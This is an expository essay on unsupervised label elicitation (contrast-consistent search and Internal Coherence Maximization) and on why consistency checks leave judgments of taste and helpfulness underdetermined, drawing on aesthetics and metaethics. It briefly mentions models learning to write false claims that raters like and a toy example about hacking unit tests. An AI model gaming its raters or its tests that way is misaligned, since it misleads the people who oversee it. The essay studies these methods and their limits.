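# Weak Logical Constraints and Underdetermined Labels in Judgments of Preference and Taste

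## Labeling data by a model's own consistency judgments

Unsupervised elicitation methods get a language model to label data without showing it any correct answers. Some of these methods rely on consistency, using a program to search for a set of labels that do not contradict one another and that the model can readily predict from each other. On factual questions, contradictions expose many wrong sets of labels. For example, two solutions to one arithmetic problem that end in different numbers cannot both be right. Questions of quality, taste or helpfulness produce far fewer contradictions. One set of labels may prefer the first of two poems and another set the second, both without contradiction, and consistency gives no reason to choose between them.

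### Models, labels and preference pairs

A pretrained model is a language model that has been trained only to predict text, and not yet to act as an assistant. Given a passage, it returns a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. To get a judgment from the model, a program can give it a question, a proposed answer and the words "I think this Claim is", then compare the probabilities of "True" and "False". The more probable word becomes the claim's label. A labeling is a set of labels, one for every claim in a dataset.

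A preference pair consists of two items, such as two responses to one query, and a judge has to pick the better one. In one pair from Alpaca, a dataset of queries with two assistant responses each, the user asks the assistant to design a medium-level sudoku. Response A says a puzzle is attached. Response B describes a nine-by-nine grid and begins to explain how to fill it in. The claim to be labeled is that Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B. Neither response looks much like what the user wanted, which is not unusual. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer need only be better than the alternatives, and sometimes all of them are wrong.

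Developers use preference pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train an assistant to produce responses that score highly. People usually supply the labels. Lambert writes that a smaller contract for such data costs around $500,000, and that a response's opening, length or flattery can sway raters too much. The rating scale also affects the labels, since a five-point scale lets raters declare a tie and an eight-point scale does not.

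The main reason for wanting to do without human judges is their unreliability rather than their cost. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, observe that a model may imitate the mistakes in its human labels or learn to write false claims that raters like. They expect this to get worse in domains where human feedback is less reliable. Mathematics and programming partly avoid the problem because a program can check the result. In creative writing and open-ended questions, several outcomes may be valid, and their quality depends on context and preference, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. The same survey warns that training signals become more vulnerable to correlated errors as they depend less on independent evidence. This warning bears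 strongly on a model that labels its own data, since it relies on almost no independent evidence.

### An earlier method: contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, an influential method that uses consistency in place of labels. It looks for answers in a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing a text, rather than in its output. Burns and colleagues turned each yes-no question into a contrast pair, the same question answered once with "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activations for both versions. They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No", so that the difference between the two words would not dominate. They then trained a probe, a small linear classifier that turns an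 activation into a probability of being true (p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version). The loss for each question adds two terms. The first, [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]², is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. The second, min(p⁺, p⁻)², is zero when one of them is 0, and it penalizes a probe that returns 0.5 for everything, which would satisfy the first term perfectly. Trained without labels, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated outputs. However, replacing every probability p in a consistent probe with 1 − p leaves the loss unchanged, so the probe sorts claims into two groups without identifying which group is true. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. They also suggested that the true group could in principle be identified by joining a claim from each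 group with "and". The combined claim must be false, so the group the probe puts it in is the false one.

Other things besides truth also flip between a claim and its negation. Canavan and colleagues describe 2023 work in which Farquhar and others got the probe to track whether a character in the prompt agreed with a statement instead of whether the statement was correct. Such a probe meets the consistency condition just as well as one that tracks truth.

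### The score that ICM maximizes

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which is meant to do better by adding a second criterion. ICM is designed to work with a model's ordinary outputs. Its inputs are a list of unlabeled claims x₁ to x_N, a pretrained model and a consistency constraint, which is a rule that forbids certain combinations of labels. Its output is a labeling y₁ to y_N.

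The added criterion is mutual predictability. Take a labeled dataset D and hide one label. Put all the other claims into the prompt with their labels, as worked examples, and read off the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. Do this for each claim in turn and add up the logarithms:

P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled claims)

Every term is zero or negative, so a good labeling has a sum close to zero. With 100 claims, P is about −10.5 if the model gives each hidden label a probability of 0.9, and about −69 if it can only guess. A high P means that the labels look as if a single rule produced them, and that the model can learn this rule from examples. The rule may not be the one the user had in mind.

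Labeling every claim True is an easy way to get a high value, because a model that has just read 99 claims marked True will confidently predict True for the hundredth. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency constraint, this collapse remained rare on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, but happened almost every time on Alpaca's preference pairs.

To block it, ICM counts inconsistencies. A function c compares two labeled claims and equals 1 if their labels clash, 0 if they do not, and the count runs over all pairs:

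I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

The constraints behind c are simple. Two solutions to the same problem in GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems, cannot both be True if their final answers differ. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues for the blog of the AI company Anthropic, gives the same rule for rival answers to a TruthfulQA question. For preference pairs, they use asymmetry: "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be True.

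In a January 2026 follow-up, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues explained that the consistency check for TruthfulQA grouped answers using the benchmark's own correct labels. For example, one question asks for the largest European city that is not a national capital, and the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same correct label. The check requires all four to be True or all four to be False, so a model that marks London False because it knows London is a capital must also mark the other three False. This leaks information about the correct answers into a supposedly unsupervised method, which makes the accuracy on TruthfulQA weak evidence for what consistency can do by itself. The rule for preference pairs has no such leak, but it has a weaker and a stricter version. Taken literally, "not both True" allows both claims to be False, which amounts to a tie. The worked example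 in Wen and colleagues and the reimplementation by Shrivastava and colleagues both require exactly one of the two to be True.

The overall score combines the two quantities:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

The weight α starts at 50, and Wen and colleagues sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search rejected too many labels. These values strongly favor P over consistency. The double sum counts each clashing pair twice, so one clash lowers U by 2 points. At α = 50, a gain of 0.04 in P offsets this, and raising the probability of a single label from 0.90 to 0.94 produces roughly that gain. Unsurprisingly, maximizing U alone left substantial inconsistencies in their labels, so the algorithm repairs clashes in a separate step.

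### The search, step by step

N claims have 2^N possible labelings, too many to score one by one for any dataset of realistic size. ICM instead builds a labeling gradually, using a procedure inspired by simulated annealing. This search technique sometimes accepts a change for the worse to get out of a dead end, but does so less often as the search proceeds.

The program starts by picking K claims as seeds, typically eight, labeling them at random and repairing any clashes among them. Without seeds, the model has too little context to infer the task, and its accuracy is close to chance. Labeling the whole dataset at the start, whether at random or with the model's first guesses, often traps the search in a poor state. Wen and colleagues settled on eight by trial as a compromise. In one test on TruthfulQA, even seeds that were all wrong lowered accuracy only moderately.

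In each round that follows, the program draws a claim, which may be new or already labeled. Redrawing labeled claims means the program can correct earlier mistakes. A new claim is much more likely to be drawn, for instance a hundred times more likely, if it shares a constraint with a labeled claim. Once "A is better than B" has a label, "B is better than A" is therefore likely to come up soon. The program gives the drawn claim the label to which the model assigns the higher probability, given all the current labels.

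If the new label clashes with an old one, the repair step follows. It takes a clashing pair and computes U for every combination of labels that the constraint permits for those two claims. The best combination replaces the current one if it scores higher. Suppose both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" are labeled True. Asymmetry requires at least one label to change but doesn't determine which. Since either single change removes the clash, the choice between A and B depends only on P. Repair comes before the final scoring so that a correct new label can overturn several wrong old ones. Otherwise, the program might discard the new label for disagreeing with them.

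Finally the program compares the score after the change with the score before it. If the difference Δ is positive, the change stands. If not, it stands with probability exp(Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls with the number of rounds n:

T = max(0.01, 10 / (1 + 0.99 log n))

In the first round, T is 10, and a change that lowers the score by 5 points has about a 61% chance of being accepted. By round 1,000, T has fallen to about 1.3, and the same change has about a 2% chance.

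Because P is a sum of negative terms, adding a label lowers the score unless it makes other labels easier to predict. At α = 50, a label to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 lowers the score by about 5 points, and one with a probability of 0.5 lowers it by about 35. ICM therefore accepts confident labels more readily than doubtful ones. Shrivastava and colleagues suspected that labeling easy questions first might explain some of ICM's success. They tested this in bootstrapping, a simpler method that uses a model's predictions from one round as the examples in the next round's prompt. After several rounds, keeping only the most confident predictions did not do much better than keeping a random selection.

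Wen and colleagues needed an average of two to four rounds per claim to label 128 claims. Each round takes a lot of computation because P must be recomputed with one pass through the model for every labeled claim, and the total number of passes grows with the square of the dataset's size. Shrivastava and colleagues report that labeling 256 claims with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end processors. They also had trouble reproducing the published accuracy.

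A second version of the algorithm, for large datasets with long texts, fine-tunes the model (trains it further) instead of putting examples in the prompt. It starts from the model's own labels for the whole dataset, without random seeds, and splits the data into several parts, keeping claims that constrain one another together. For each part, it trains a model on the remaining parts and uses that model to relabel the part left out. It repairs inconsistencies more crudely than the first version, by keeping the label in which the model is most confident within each group of connected claims and changing the others to fit. For a preference pair, the more confident prediction therefore determines the labels of both mirror-image claims.

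After the search, the labels are used like any other training data. On Alpaca, a model trained on ICM's labels agreed with the majority of four human raters slightly more often than one trained on ordinary human labels.

### Four claims about lying and unit tests

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with a dataset of four claims. Unit tests are short programs that check whether a piece of code works, and hacking them means making them pass without solving the problem.

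1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The constraint is that claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and likewise claims 3 and 4. Four labelings satisfy it.

| Claims 1 to 4 | Clashes | More harmless, according to the labels |
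|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0 | honesty; correct code |
| True, False, True, False | 0 | lying; hacking the tests |
| False, True, True, False | 0 | honesty; hacking the tests |
| True, False, False, True | 0 | lying; correct code |

The intended labeling, shown in the top row, gets the highest score. Claims 2 and 4 support each other because a model given "honesty is more harmless than lying" marked True will predict that the claim in favor of correct code is True as well. Wen and colleagues add that the model assigns a higher probability to both claims being True than to both being False.

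The row below it, with every label flipped, has no clashes either. It is also coherent in its own way, because a labeler who used "harmless" to mean "harmful" throughout would produce it. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives each hidden label a probability of 0.9 under the intended labeling and 0.6 under the flipped one. Then P is about −0.42 for the intended labeling and −2.04 for the flipped one, I is zero for both, and at α = 50 the scores are roughly −21 and −102. The whole gap of 81 points comes from predictability. The test with "and" that Burns and colleagues proposed would not help, since under both labelings lying and honesty cannot each be more harmless than the other.

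No constraint connects the claims about honesty with the claims about code, so the two mixed labelings also pass. If they score lower, it is because the model has read a lot of text in which honesty and honest work go together. Most people would accept that result here. But if the claims compared two poems instead of lying and honesty, the flipped labeling may just reflect a different reader's taste.

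Researchers disagree about how much of ICM's performance comes from mutual predictability. Wen and colleagues regard it as the most important term and treat logical consistency mainly as a guard against collapse. Shrivastava and colleagues found that bootstrapping and enforced consistency were the most useful ingredients. A simple combination of the two closed 83% to 100% of the gap between asking the model directly and prompting it with many correctly labeled examples. A researcher who supervised follow-up experiments wrote under the forum post *unsupervised elicitation of language models* that the experiments had raised doubts about whether mutual predictability was "load-bearing". Under either account, though, the choice between two consistent labelings depends on the model's probabilities, because bootstrapping also takes each new label from the model's probabilities given earlier labels.

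Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the supervision in such methods comes from the pretrained model's prior. A prior is the probabilities the model gives to possible labelings, or to the concepts behind them, before it sees any labels for the task. They define the coherence of a labeling as its joint probability, calculated one label at a time with each label conditioned on those before it. ICM optimizes a variant in which each label is conditioned on all the others. They show that self-improvement succeeds when the prior approximates the process that generates the correct labels well.

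That condition is easier to interpret for arithmetic than for poems. In matters of taste, the labels may be underdetermined, meaning that several conflicting labelings satisfy every constraint equally well, and there may be no single correct labeling for the prior to approximate. This difficulty doesn't show up in the usual test datasets because, as Canavan and colleagues point out, they often contain only items to which the model can give a well-defined answer.

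## Which consistency checks apply to facts and which to taste

ICM checks only exclusivity (two rival answers can't both be True) and asymmetry (if A is better than B, B can't be better than A). A program could add other logical constraints. Negation requires a claim and its denial to have opposite labels. Entailment requires that if a claim is labeled True, anything that follows from it is not labeled False. Completeness requires a verdict on every pair, and transitivity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

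The table shows what each check forbids. Some of the factual examples come from a GSM8K problem about Arnel, who has ten boxes with the same number of pencils in each. The others compare the lengths of rivers.

| Check | Factual claims | "Poem A is better than poem B" |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Each box holds 5 pencils" and its denial get opposite labels. | The claim and "A is not better than B" get opposite labels, but "not better" leaves room for a tie. |
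| Exclusive answers | 5 pencils per box rules out 4, 6 and every other number. | Many poems can be good at once. Only "the best" admits a single winner. |
| Entailment | 5 pencils per box means 50 pencils in ten boxes. | Hardly any description of the two poems settles the label. |
| Asymmetry | If the Danube is longer than the Rhine, the Rhine is not longer than the Danube. | If A is better than B, B is not better than A. |
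| Completeness | One river is longer, or the two are equally long. | One poem is better, or they are equally good, or possibly neither. |
| Transitivity | The Danube is longer than the Rhine and the Rhine is longer than the Thames, so the Danube is longer than the Thames. | The same inference holds, provided one standard governs all three comparisons. |

Asymmetry and transitivity apply almost identically to facts and to taste, because they follow from the meaning of comparatives such as "longer" and "better". They are weak on their own, even for facts. In one experiment by Wen and colleagues, the task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written, and asymmetry was the only constraint. Five human annotators labeled such pairs with perfect consistency but were right about only 60% of the test pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Consistency becomes a strong test of factual claims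 when there are also many entailments and mutually exclusive answers, and judgments of taste have few of either.

### Three ways of not preferring A

A False label on a factual claim is easy to interpret. If it is false that each box holds five pencils, each box holds some other number. A False label on "poem A is better than poem B" could stand for several opinions, and a debate about moral language helps to separate them. Schroeder (2008), in *How expressivists can and should solve their problem with negation*, credits the philosopher Nicholas Unwin with the observation that "not" fits into "Jon thinks that murdering is wrong" in three places. For poems, the corresponding sentences are:

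1. Jon does not think that A is better than B.
2. Jon thinks that A is not better than B.
3. Jon thinks that B is better than A.

The first is true if Jon has never read the poems. In the second, Jon has a definite view, though he may consider the poems equally good. Jon ranks B above A only in the third.

These distinctions are a problem for expressivism, the view that a value claim expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than a factual belief. Some philosophers extend the view to claims about what is funny, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism*. The problem is that "Jon disapproves of murdering" has only two places for a "not". Jon may not disapprove of murdering, or he may disapprove of not murdering, but neither is the same as thinking that murdering is permissible.

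Schroeder proves that denying that something is wrong cannot express disapproval of something else, and a simpler version of the proof works for preferences. If "A is not better than B" expressed a preference for B over A, then "B is not better than A" would express a preference for A over B. These preferences conflict, so anyone who accepted both sentences would be inconsistent. But a reader who finds two poems A and B equally good accepts both sentences without inconsistency, so the denial must express some other attitude. In the moral case, Schroeder calls this attitude tolerance, and objects that expressivists assume it conflicts with disapproval but cannot explain why.

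Several philosophers think the gap can be closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* describes a proposal by James Dreier, who takes preference as the basic attitude and looks for a way to tell indifference from indecision. Alex Silk builds an ordering from weak preference, or ranking one thing at least as high as another. *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem* argues that the same puzzle arises outside ethics and disappears once the sentences' hidden logical structure is made explicit. Labeling doesn't depend on who is right about expressivism, because on any of these accounts an undecided reader, an indifferent reader and a reader who prefers B hold three different opinions, and a two-valued label cannot distinguish them.

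ICM merges the three opinions in two steps. It first gives each claim the label to which the model assigns the higher probability, so indecision becomes True or False. If the label is False and the rule requires exactly one of two mirror-image claims to be True, the repair step then changes "A is not better" to "B is better".

Contrast-consistent search can go wrong in a similar way if the two statements in a pair are not exact negations of each other, because its loss penalizes probabilities that do not sum to 1. The answers "yes" and "no" to "Is A better than B?" are exact negations, since "no" covers ties, but "A is better" and "B is better" can both be false. If the poems are equally good, a probe that correctly gives both statements a probability of 0 has a loss of 1, while a probe that arbitrarily gives one statement a probability of 1 and the other 0 has a loss of 0.

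### Ties and parity

Different answers to a question exclude each other only if the question has just one correct answer. If each box holds five pencils, no other number can be right. But a magazine can contain any number of good poems, so a True label on "this poem is good" doesn't constrain the labels of the others. Comparisons are slightly more constrained because of asymmetry, which means that "poem A is better than poem B" and "poem B is better than poem A" can't both be True. The stricter rule that exactly one of them is True also assumes that there are no ties.

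In the experiment with blog posts, this assumption was correct by design, since each pair contained one post by a man and one by a woman. For two poems, it is a claim about their value, and it is false if they are equally good. There may also be pairs in which neither poem is better but "equally good" is wrong too.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, attacks what she calls the Trichotomy Thesis, which says that if two things are comparable in value, the first must be better than the second, worse, or equally good. She starts from the small-improvement argument, which earlier philosophers had used to show that some things are incomparable. A person might taste a cup of sharp, pungent coffee and a cup of soothing jasmine tea and judge that neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea would taste better than the original tea, but it still might not taste better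 than the coffee. If the coffee and the original tea had been equally good, anything better than the tea would also have been better than the coffee. So they were not equally good, and neither was better.

One reply is that one of the drinks is better, or the two are equal, and the taster doesn't know it. Chang answers that people have authority over which of two drinks tastes better *to them*, so it is hard to see what fact they could be missing. This answer is weaker when a judgment is supposed to be about more than the judge's own taste. Chang therefore adds a case in which an appointments committee studies the writings of two philosophers, Aye and Bea, at length and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She argues that the committee has positive evidence for its conclusion, and that anyone who thinks such committees are always mistaken should explain why so many careful people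 make the same error.

Another reply attributes the difficulty to vagueness. "Better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, and the comparison between the two drinks may be one. In a later paper, Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone does not rule this out, so the case against trichotomy needs a separate argument about vagueness.

Chang also denies that such items are incomparable. Suppose Mozart is neither more creative than Michelangelo, nor less creative, nor equally creative. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a very bad sculptor called Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly comparable with Talentlessi, since he is far more creative. If a small change in a single respect cannot make two comparable artists incomparable, Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.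 Chang calls this fourth relation "on a par". Padoan (2026), in *On the Possibility of Parity*, attributes the difficulty to the two artists showing different aspects of creativity to different degrees, and treats such values as vectors, which here are lists with one number for each aspect. If one artist scores higher on one aspect and the other on another, the lists do not determine an overall winner until someone decides how much each number should count.

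If two poems are equal, on a par or incomparable, neither is better, so "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" should both be labeled False. Whether parity exists is disputed, but the labels should be the same either way. The exactly-one rule wrongly forbids labeling both statements False.

Allowing ties creates a different problem if a program treats two False labels as "equally good". The program records the coffee as equal to both the original tea and the more fragrant one, and then infers that the two teas are equal. This contradicts the judgment that the more fragrant tea is better, so the program would report an error in a set of judgments that Chang considers reasonable.

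### From description to verdict

Entailment is the most useful check for facts because it connects a claim to many others. If each of Arnel's ten boxes holds five pencils, he has fifty pencils, which is more than forty and an even number. Checking these claims against each other can reveal a mistake in any of them. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes extending contrast-consistent search from a single claim and its denial to a set of related events. The loss would measure how far the model's probabilities are from any set consistent with the logical connections between the events, so its usefulness as a check would depend on how many connections there are.

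Very few consistency checks seem to apply to taste. The classic argument is in Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), which distinguishes two kinds of remarks about art. Anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can see that a painting uses pale colors or has kneeling figures in the foreground. Seeing that it is delicate, balanced or lifeless takes a further sensitivity, which Sibley calls taste. Aesthetic qualities depend on non-aesthetic features, and a critic can point to pale colors to explain why a vase is delicate. But according to Sibley, no list of such features guarantees that an aesthetic term applies.

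Sibley's claim is stronger than the familiar point that aesthetic terms have no strict definition. "Intelligent" has none either, but if someone grasps instructions quickly, marshals evidence well and solves hard chess problems, at some point nobody can deny that the person is intelligent. Each of these abilities also counts only in favor of intelligence. In contrast, no set of such features guarantees that something is delicate. A vase may be pale pink, slightly curving and lightly mottled, and still be insipid. Some features can even count either for or against a work, as when a regular meter makes one poem powerful and another monotonous.

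Sibley accepts that some features are *characteristically* associated with an aesthetic quality, as pale colors are with delicacy. ICM's two criteria treat such associations differently. The associations can contribute to mutual predictability, because if most of the vases labeled delicate are pale, a model can predict with some confidence that the next pale vase is delicate too. A consistency constraint, however, needs a rule without exceptions, and these associations have exceptions. Sibley imagines a person without taste who works out rules of thumb from observation and often says the right thing, though a slight change in an object could make those rules fail at any time.

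Sibley's argument needs another step before it applies to "this poem is better", because it concerns terms such as "delicate", which he deliberately separates from overall verdicts such as "good" and from personal liking. Reaching a verdict from a description of two poems therefore takes two doubtful inferences, first from the words on the page to qualities such as balance or profundity, and then from those qualities to overall merit. The philosopher Helen Knight held that both inferences have recognizable criteria: a turned-up nose and a pointed chin are criteria for a "piquant" face, and balance and profundity are criteria for good art. Sibley rejects both claims but argues only against the first. Even if Knight is right, a list of criteria will not rank a balanced poem against a profound one unless the criteria are weighted.

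Sibley's claim has exceptions, several of which he gives himself. A description can rule out an aesthetic term. A painting entirely in very pale blues and greys cannot be garish. *Aesthetic Appraisal* regards this talk of negative conditions as a source of confusion, but someone who labeled such a painting garish would clearly have misunderstood the word. In a few cases a description may even be enough to guarantee that an aesthetic term applies. Sibley allows that a face with one red, rheumy eye, the other eye missing, a wart-covered nose and a greenish pallor may have to be ugly. One aesthetic term can also entail another. Sibley quotes Johnson's dictionary, which defines "handsome" as "beautiful with dignity", so labeling a building handsome but not beautiful would contradict the definition.

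A program could turn these exceptions into constraints, but they would rarely decide a comparison. Knowing that neither of two poems is garish does not help rank them. Comparing a poem with a slightly damaged copy of itself does not help much either. Chang points out that a small loss in one respect need not make something worse overall, and Sibley notes that the same color may complete one picture and spoil another.

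We can also infer little about one verdict from another. If A is better than B because of its regular meter, it does not follow that C, which has a regular meter, is better than D, which lacks one. Logic alone can't settle even easy comparisons. Nearly everyone would rank Mozart above Talentlessi, but a labeling that puts Talentlessi first contains no contradiction. A model that avoids that labeling does so because of what it has learned about artists.

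### Whose standard?

Descriptions entail verdicts once someone has fixed a standard. If a contest's rule is that the shorter poem wins, you can pick the winner of any pair by counting words. Ordinary claims about taste leave the standard unstated, and two people may be using different ones.

Kölbel (2003), in *Faultless Disagreement*, defines a faultless disagreement as a case in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity believes the reverse. Both know the paintings well and have thought about the matter. Many people would say that neither is at fault. Kölbel claims only that some disagreements about taste are faultless. Others do involve errors, as when a person has forgotten what one of the works looks like.

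A short proof seems to show that faultless disagreement is impossible. Olivia believes that Matisse is better, and Felicity believes that he is not. One of these beliefs must be untrue, and believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake. Realists accept that one of them is wrong, even if nobody can find out which.

Others deny that Olivia and Felicity disagree. On this view, which Kölbel calls indexical relativism and which is also called contextualism, each woman is talking about her own preferences, so Olivia's statement "Matisse is better" means "I prefer Matisse". Kölbel objects that people treat these beliefs differently when their taste changes. Someone who preferred Matisse on Monday but no longer does on Wednesday may conclude that Monday's belief "Matisse is better" was false, even though Monday's belief "I prefer Matisse" was true.

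*Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste* (Lasersohn, 2005) gives another argument against the contextualist view. If John calls the chili tasty, Mary can reply, "No, it's not." If John says he is a doctor, it would be absurd for Mary to reply, "No, I'm not a doctor." Mary's "No" makes sense in the first exchange because she is denying exactly what John asserted. Reading "tasty" or "fun" as relative to the speakers' group doesn't rescue the view. Mary would then be wrong to keep insisting that a roller coaster isn't fun after a survey showed that most of the group enjoyed it, but ordinary speakers don't treat such a survey as settling the dispute.

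Lasersohn and Kölbel both conclude that the two speakers contradict each other and that both can be right. The claim has the same content for both speakers, but its truth depends on a person's tastes or, in Kölbel's term, perspective. A belief is mistaken only if it is untrue from the believer's own perspective. *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism* explains that the conflict is still real because the two speakers' claims cannot both be accurate from any single point of assessment, though the speakers may occupy different points.

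None of these theories has won general acceptance. *The nature of disagreement* (2021) rejects both relativism and the idea of absolute truth about taste, and treats such disputes as clashes between incompatible preferences. *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* notes that philosophers have cited the same kind of example for and against contextualism, relativism and realism. How far the theories extend is also uncertain. Lasersohn discusses "fun" and "tasty" but leaves "good" and "beautiful" open. Kant thought that a judgment of taste has to be both subjective and universal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* explains. On his view, someone who calls a poem beautiful expects others to agree, unlike someone who merely likes chili.

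If a dataset contains John's label of True and Mary's label of False for "A is better than B", the theories treat the labels differently. For a contextualist, the labels belong to two different claims and do not conflict. For a relativist, they conflict, but deleting one as an error may remove a label that was correct by the labeler's standard. For a realist, one label is wrong, but consistency does not show which. ICM's consistency function cannot distinguish these situations because it receives only claims and labels, not whose standard applies. A model trained on many people's writing could apply one reader's standard to the first pair of poems and another's to the second.

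Mixed standards can also break transitivity. Suppose three readers rank three poems as follows.

| Reader | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

Each person's ranking is transitive, but Ana and Cleo prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A. Labels that follow the majority on each pair therefore form a cycle. Someone who enforces transitivity has to overrule the majority on at least one pair, and transitivity doesn't determine which. The cycle may arise because the labels combine several standards, or equally from carelessness, and language models used as judges do produce such cycles.

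The version of transitivity in the table would also require a change to ICM, whose consistency function examines two labeled claims at a time. Any two of the claims "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A" are consistent, but all three together are contradictory. Even a program that checked all three would accept either an ordering or its exact reverse. If A is better than B and B is better than C, swapping "better" and "worse" throughout gives the order C, B, A, which is also transitive.

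### Logic within one standard

Judgments of taste still behave like other claims in ordinary reasoning. For example, this argument is valid: "If this poem is better, it should win the prize. It is better. So it should win the prize." It would not be valid if "it is better" were merely a cheer for the poem. A speaker who says "if this poem is better" is not cheering for it, so the words would change their meaning between the first sentence and the second.

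Peter Geach and John Searle raised this difficulty for moral language in the early 1960s, and it is known as the Frege-Geach problem. In one of several responses described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Blackburn suggested that a conditional expresses an attitude toward a combination of attitudes. For example, someone who says "if lying is wrong, telling your little brother to lie is wrong" approves of letting disapproval of lying lead to disapproval of telling little brother to lie. A person who accepts the conditional and disapproves of lying, but not of telling little brother to lie, has attitudes that clash. Critics answer that a clash of attitudes is not a logical contradiction.

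Grammar alone does not solve the problem either. Dreier imagines a community in which people say "Bob is hiyo" to get Bob's attention. The sentence fits grammatically after "if", but Dreier doubts that anyone would understand "If Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about."

The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that logic does not apply to taste, but relativists can accept it. Kölbel holds that claims people can disagree about without either being at fault have the same logical relations as other claims. If poem A is better than poem B by Mary's standard, then B is not better than A by that standard, and whatever follows from A's being better also holds for Mary.

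But logic only derives consequences from the verdicts a standard has already given. In the argument about the prize, a reader who thinks the poem is worse can accept the conditional but reject the premise "it is better", and so avoid the conclusion without contradiction. Factual arguments also need premises from outside logic, since logic alone doesn't determine how many pencils Arnel owns. Everyone who reads that problem, however, accepts the number of boxes and the rules of arithmetic, and these shared premises eliminate nearly every answer. Two readers of poetry may share very few premises that would eliminate a ranking.

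### Helpfulness

Consistency checks constrain judgments of helpfulness less than they constrain arithmetic. Wen and colleagues describe helpfulness and harmlessness as much more general and complex than truthfulness or mathematical correctness. But both qualities are partly factual, so the checks constrain judgments about them more than they constrain comparisons of poems.

The sudoku pair in Alpaca shows how the factual and evaluative parts of a judgment interact. The first response promises a puzzle that its text does not contain, while the second describes the grid correctly but gives only an explanation. The user's request supplies part of the standard, because a response without a puzzle doesn't provide what the user asked for. Facts can therefore support a verdict here, which Sibley would not expect for a poem. But both responses fail the request, so choosing between them means comparing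 a false promise with an explanation the user didn't ask for, and that depends on how much weight to give honesty, effort and relevance.

Chang's account of comparison fits such cases well. She argues that one thing can be better than another only in some respect, which she calls the covering consideration. This may be just a list: "goodness as a career" might combine salary, interesting work and time for family life, and helpfulness could combine accuracy, relevance, clarity and tone. If one response is at least as good on every item and better on some, most people will prefer it. But when each response is better on different items, the list does not determine which is better overall.

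The Alpaca claims make this worse by combining two considerations in one sentence: "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B." Suppose A gives fuller instructions for a dangerous task, while B gives a safer but less useful answer. A is more helpful and B is more harmless. Read literally, the claim is false, and so is the reverse claim. The exactly-one rule still requires one of them to be True, so the labeler has to trade helpfulness against safety without any guidance from the rule. For a later experiment on an assistant, Wen and colleagues added honesty as a third consideration, which creates more ways for the considerations to conflict.

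How much a comparison depends on facts varies from pair to pair. If a user asks for the product of 17 and 6 and only one response gives 102, the other is arithmetically wrong, and the verdict will usually favor the correct one. If both give 102, one in a single line and the other with a page of explanation, arithmetic can't determine which is better. A student may prefer the page and an engineer the single line, and either preference satisfies asymmetry.

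## How many labelings the checks leave open

Counting the labelings that pass a check is a simple way to measure how many it rules out. Ten claims have 2^10, or 1,024, possible labelings. The counts below are original calculations, not published results.

### Ten claims under different rules

Suppose a program has ten different numerical answers to one arithmetic problem, so at most one can be True. One labeling marks all ten False, and ten others mark a single answer True, so 11 of the 1,024 possible labelings satisfy this rule. ICM's consistency function examines only two claims at a time, but ICM can still enforce the rule by checking that no two answers in any of the 45 pairs are both marked True.

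A chain of entailments is equally restrictive. One example is the ten claims "Arnel has more than 100 pencils", "Arnel has more than 90 pencils" and so on down to "more than 10". Each claim entails the next, so every claim after a True one must also be True. A consistent labeling is therefore a run of Falses followed by a run of Trues, and there are 11 of these, including all False and all True. Arnel has 50 pencils, so the correct labeling has six Falses and then four Trues.

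Five unrelated pairs of poems, with each comparison stated both ways, again give ten claims. Each pair has four possible labelings, and "not both True" rules out one. Since the pairs do not affect each other, 3^5 = 243 labelings remain. If exactly one claim in each pair must be True, 2^5 = 32 remain.

| Ten claims | Rule | Labelings left out of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rival answers to one question | At most one is True | 11 |
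| A chain of ten claims | Each entails the next | 11 |
| Five claims and their denials | Opposite labels | 32 |
| Five pairs of poems, stated both ways | Exactly one of each two is True | 32 |
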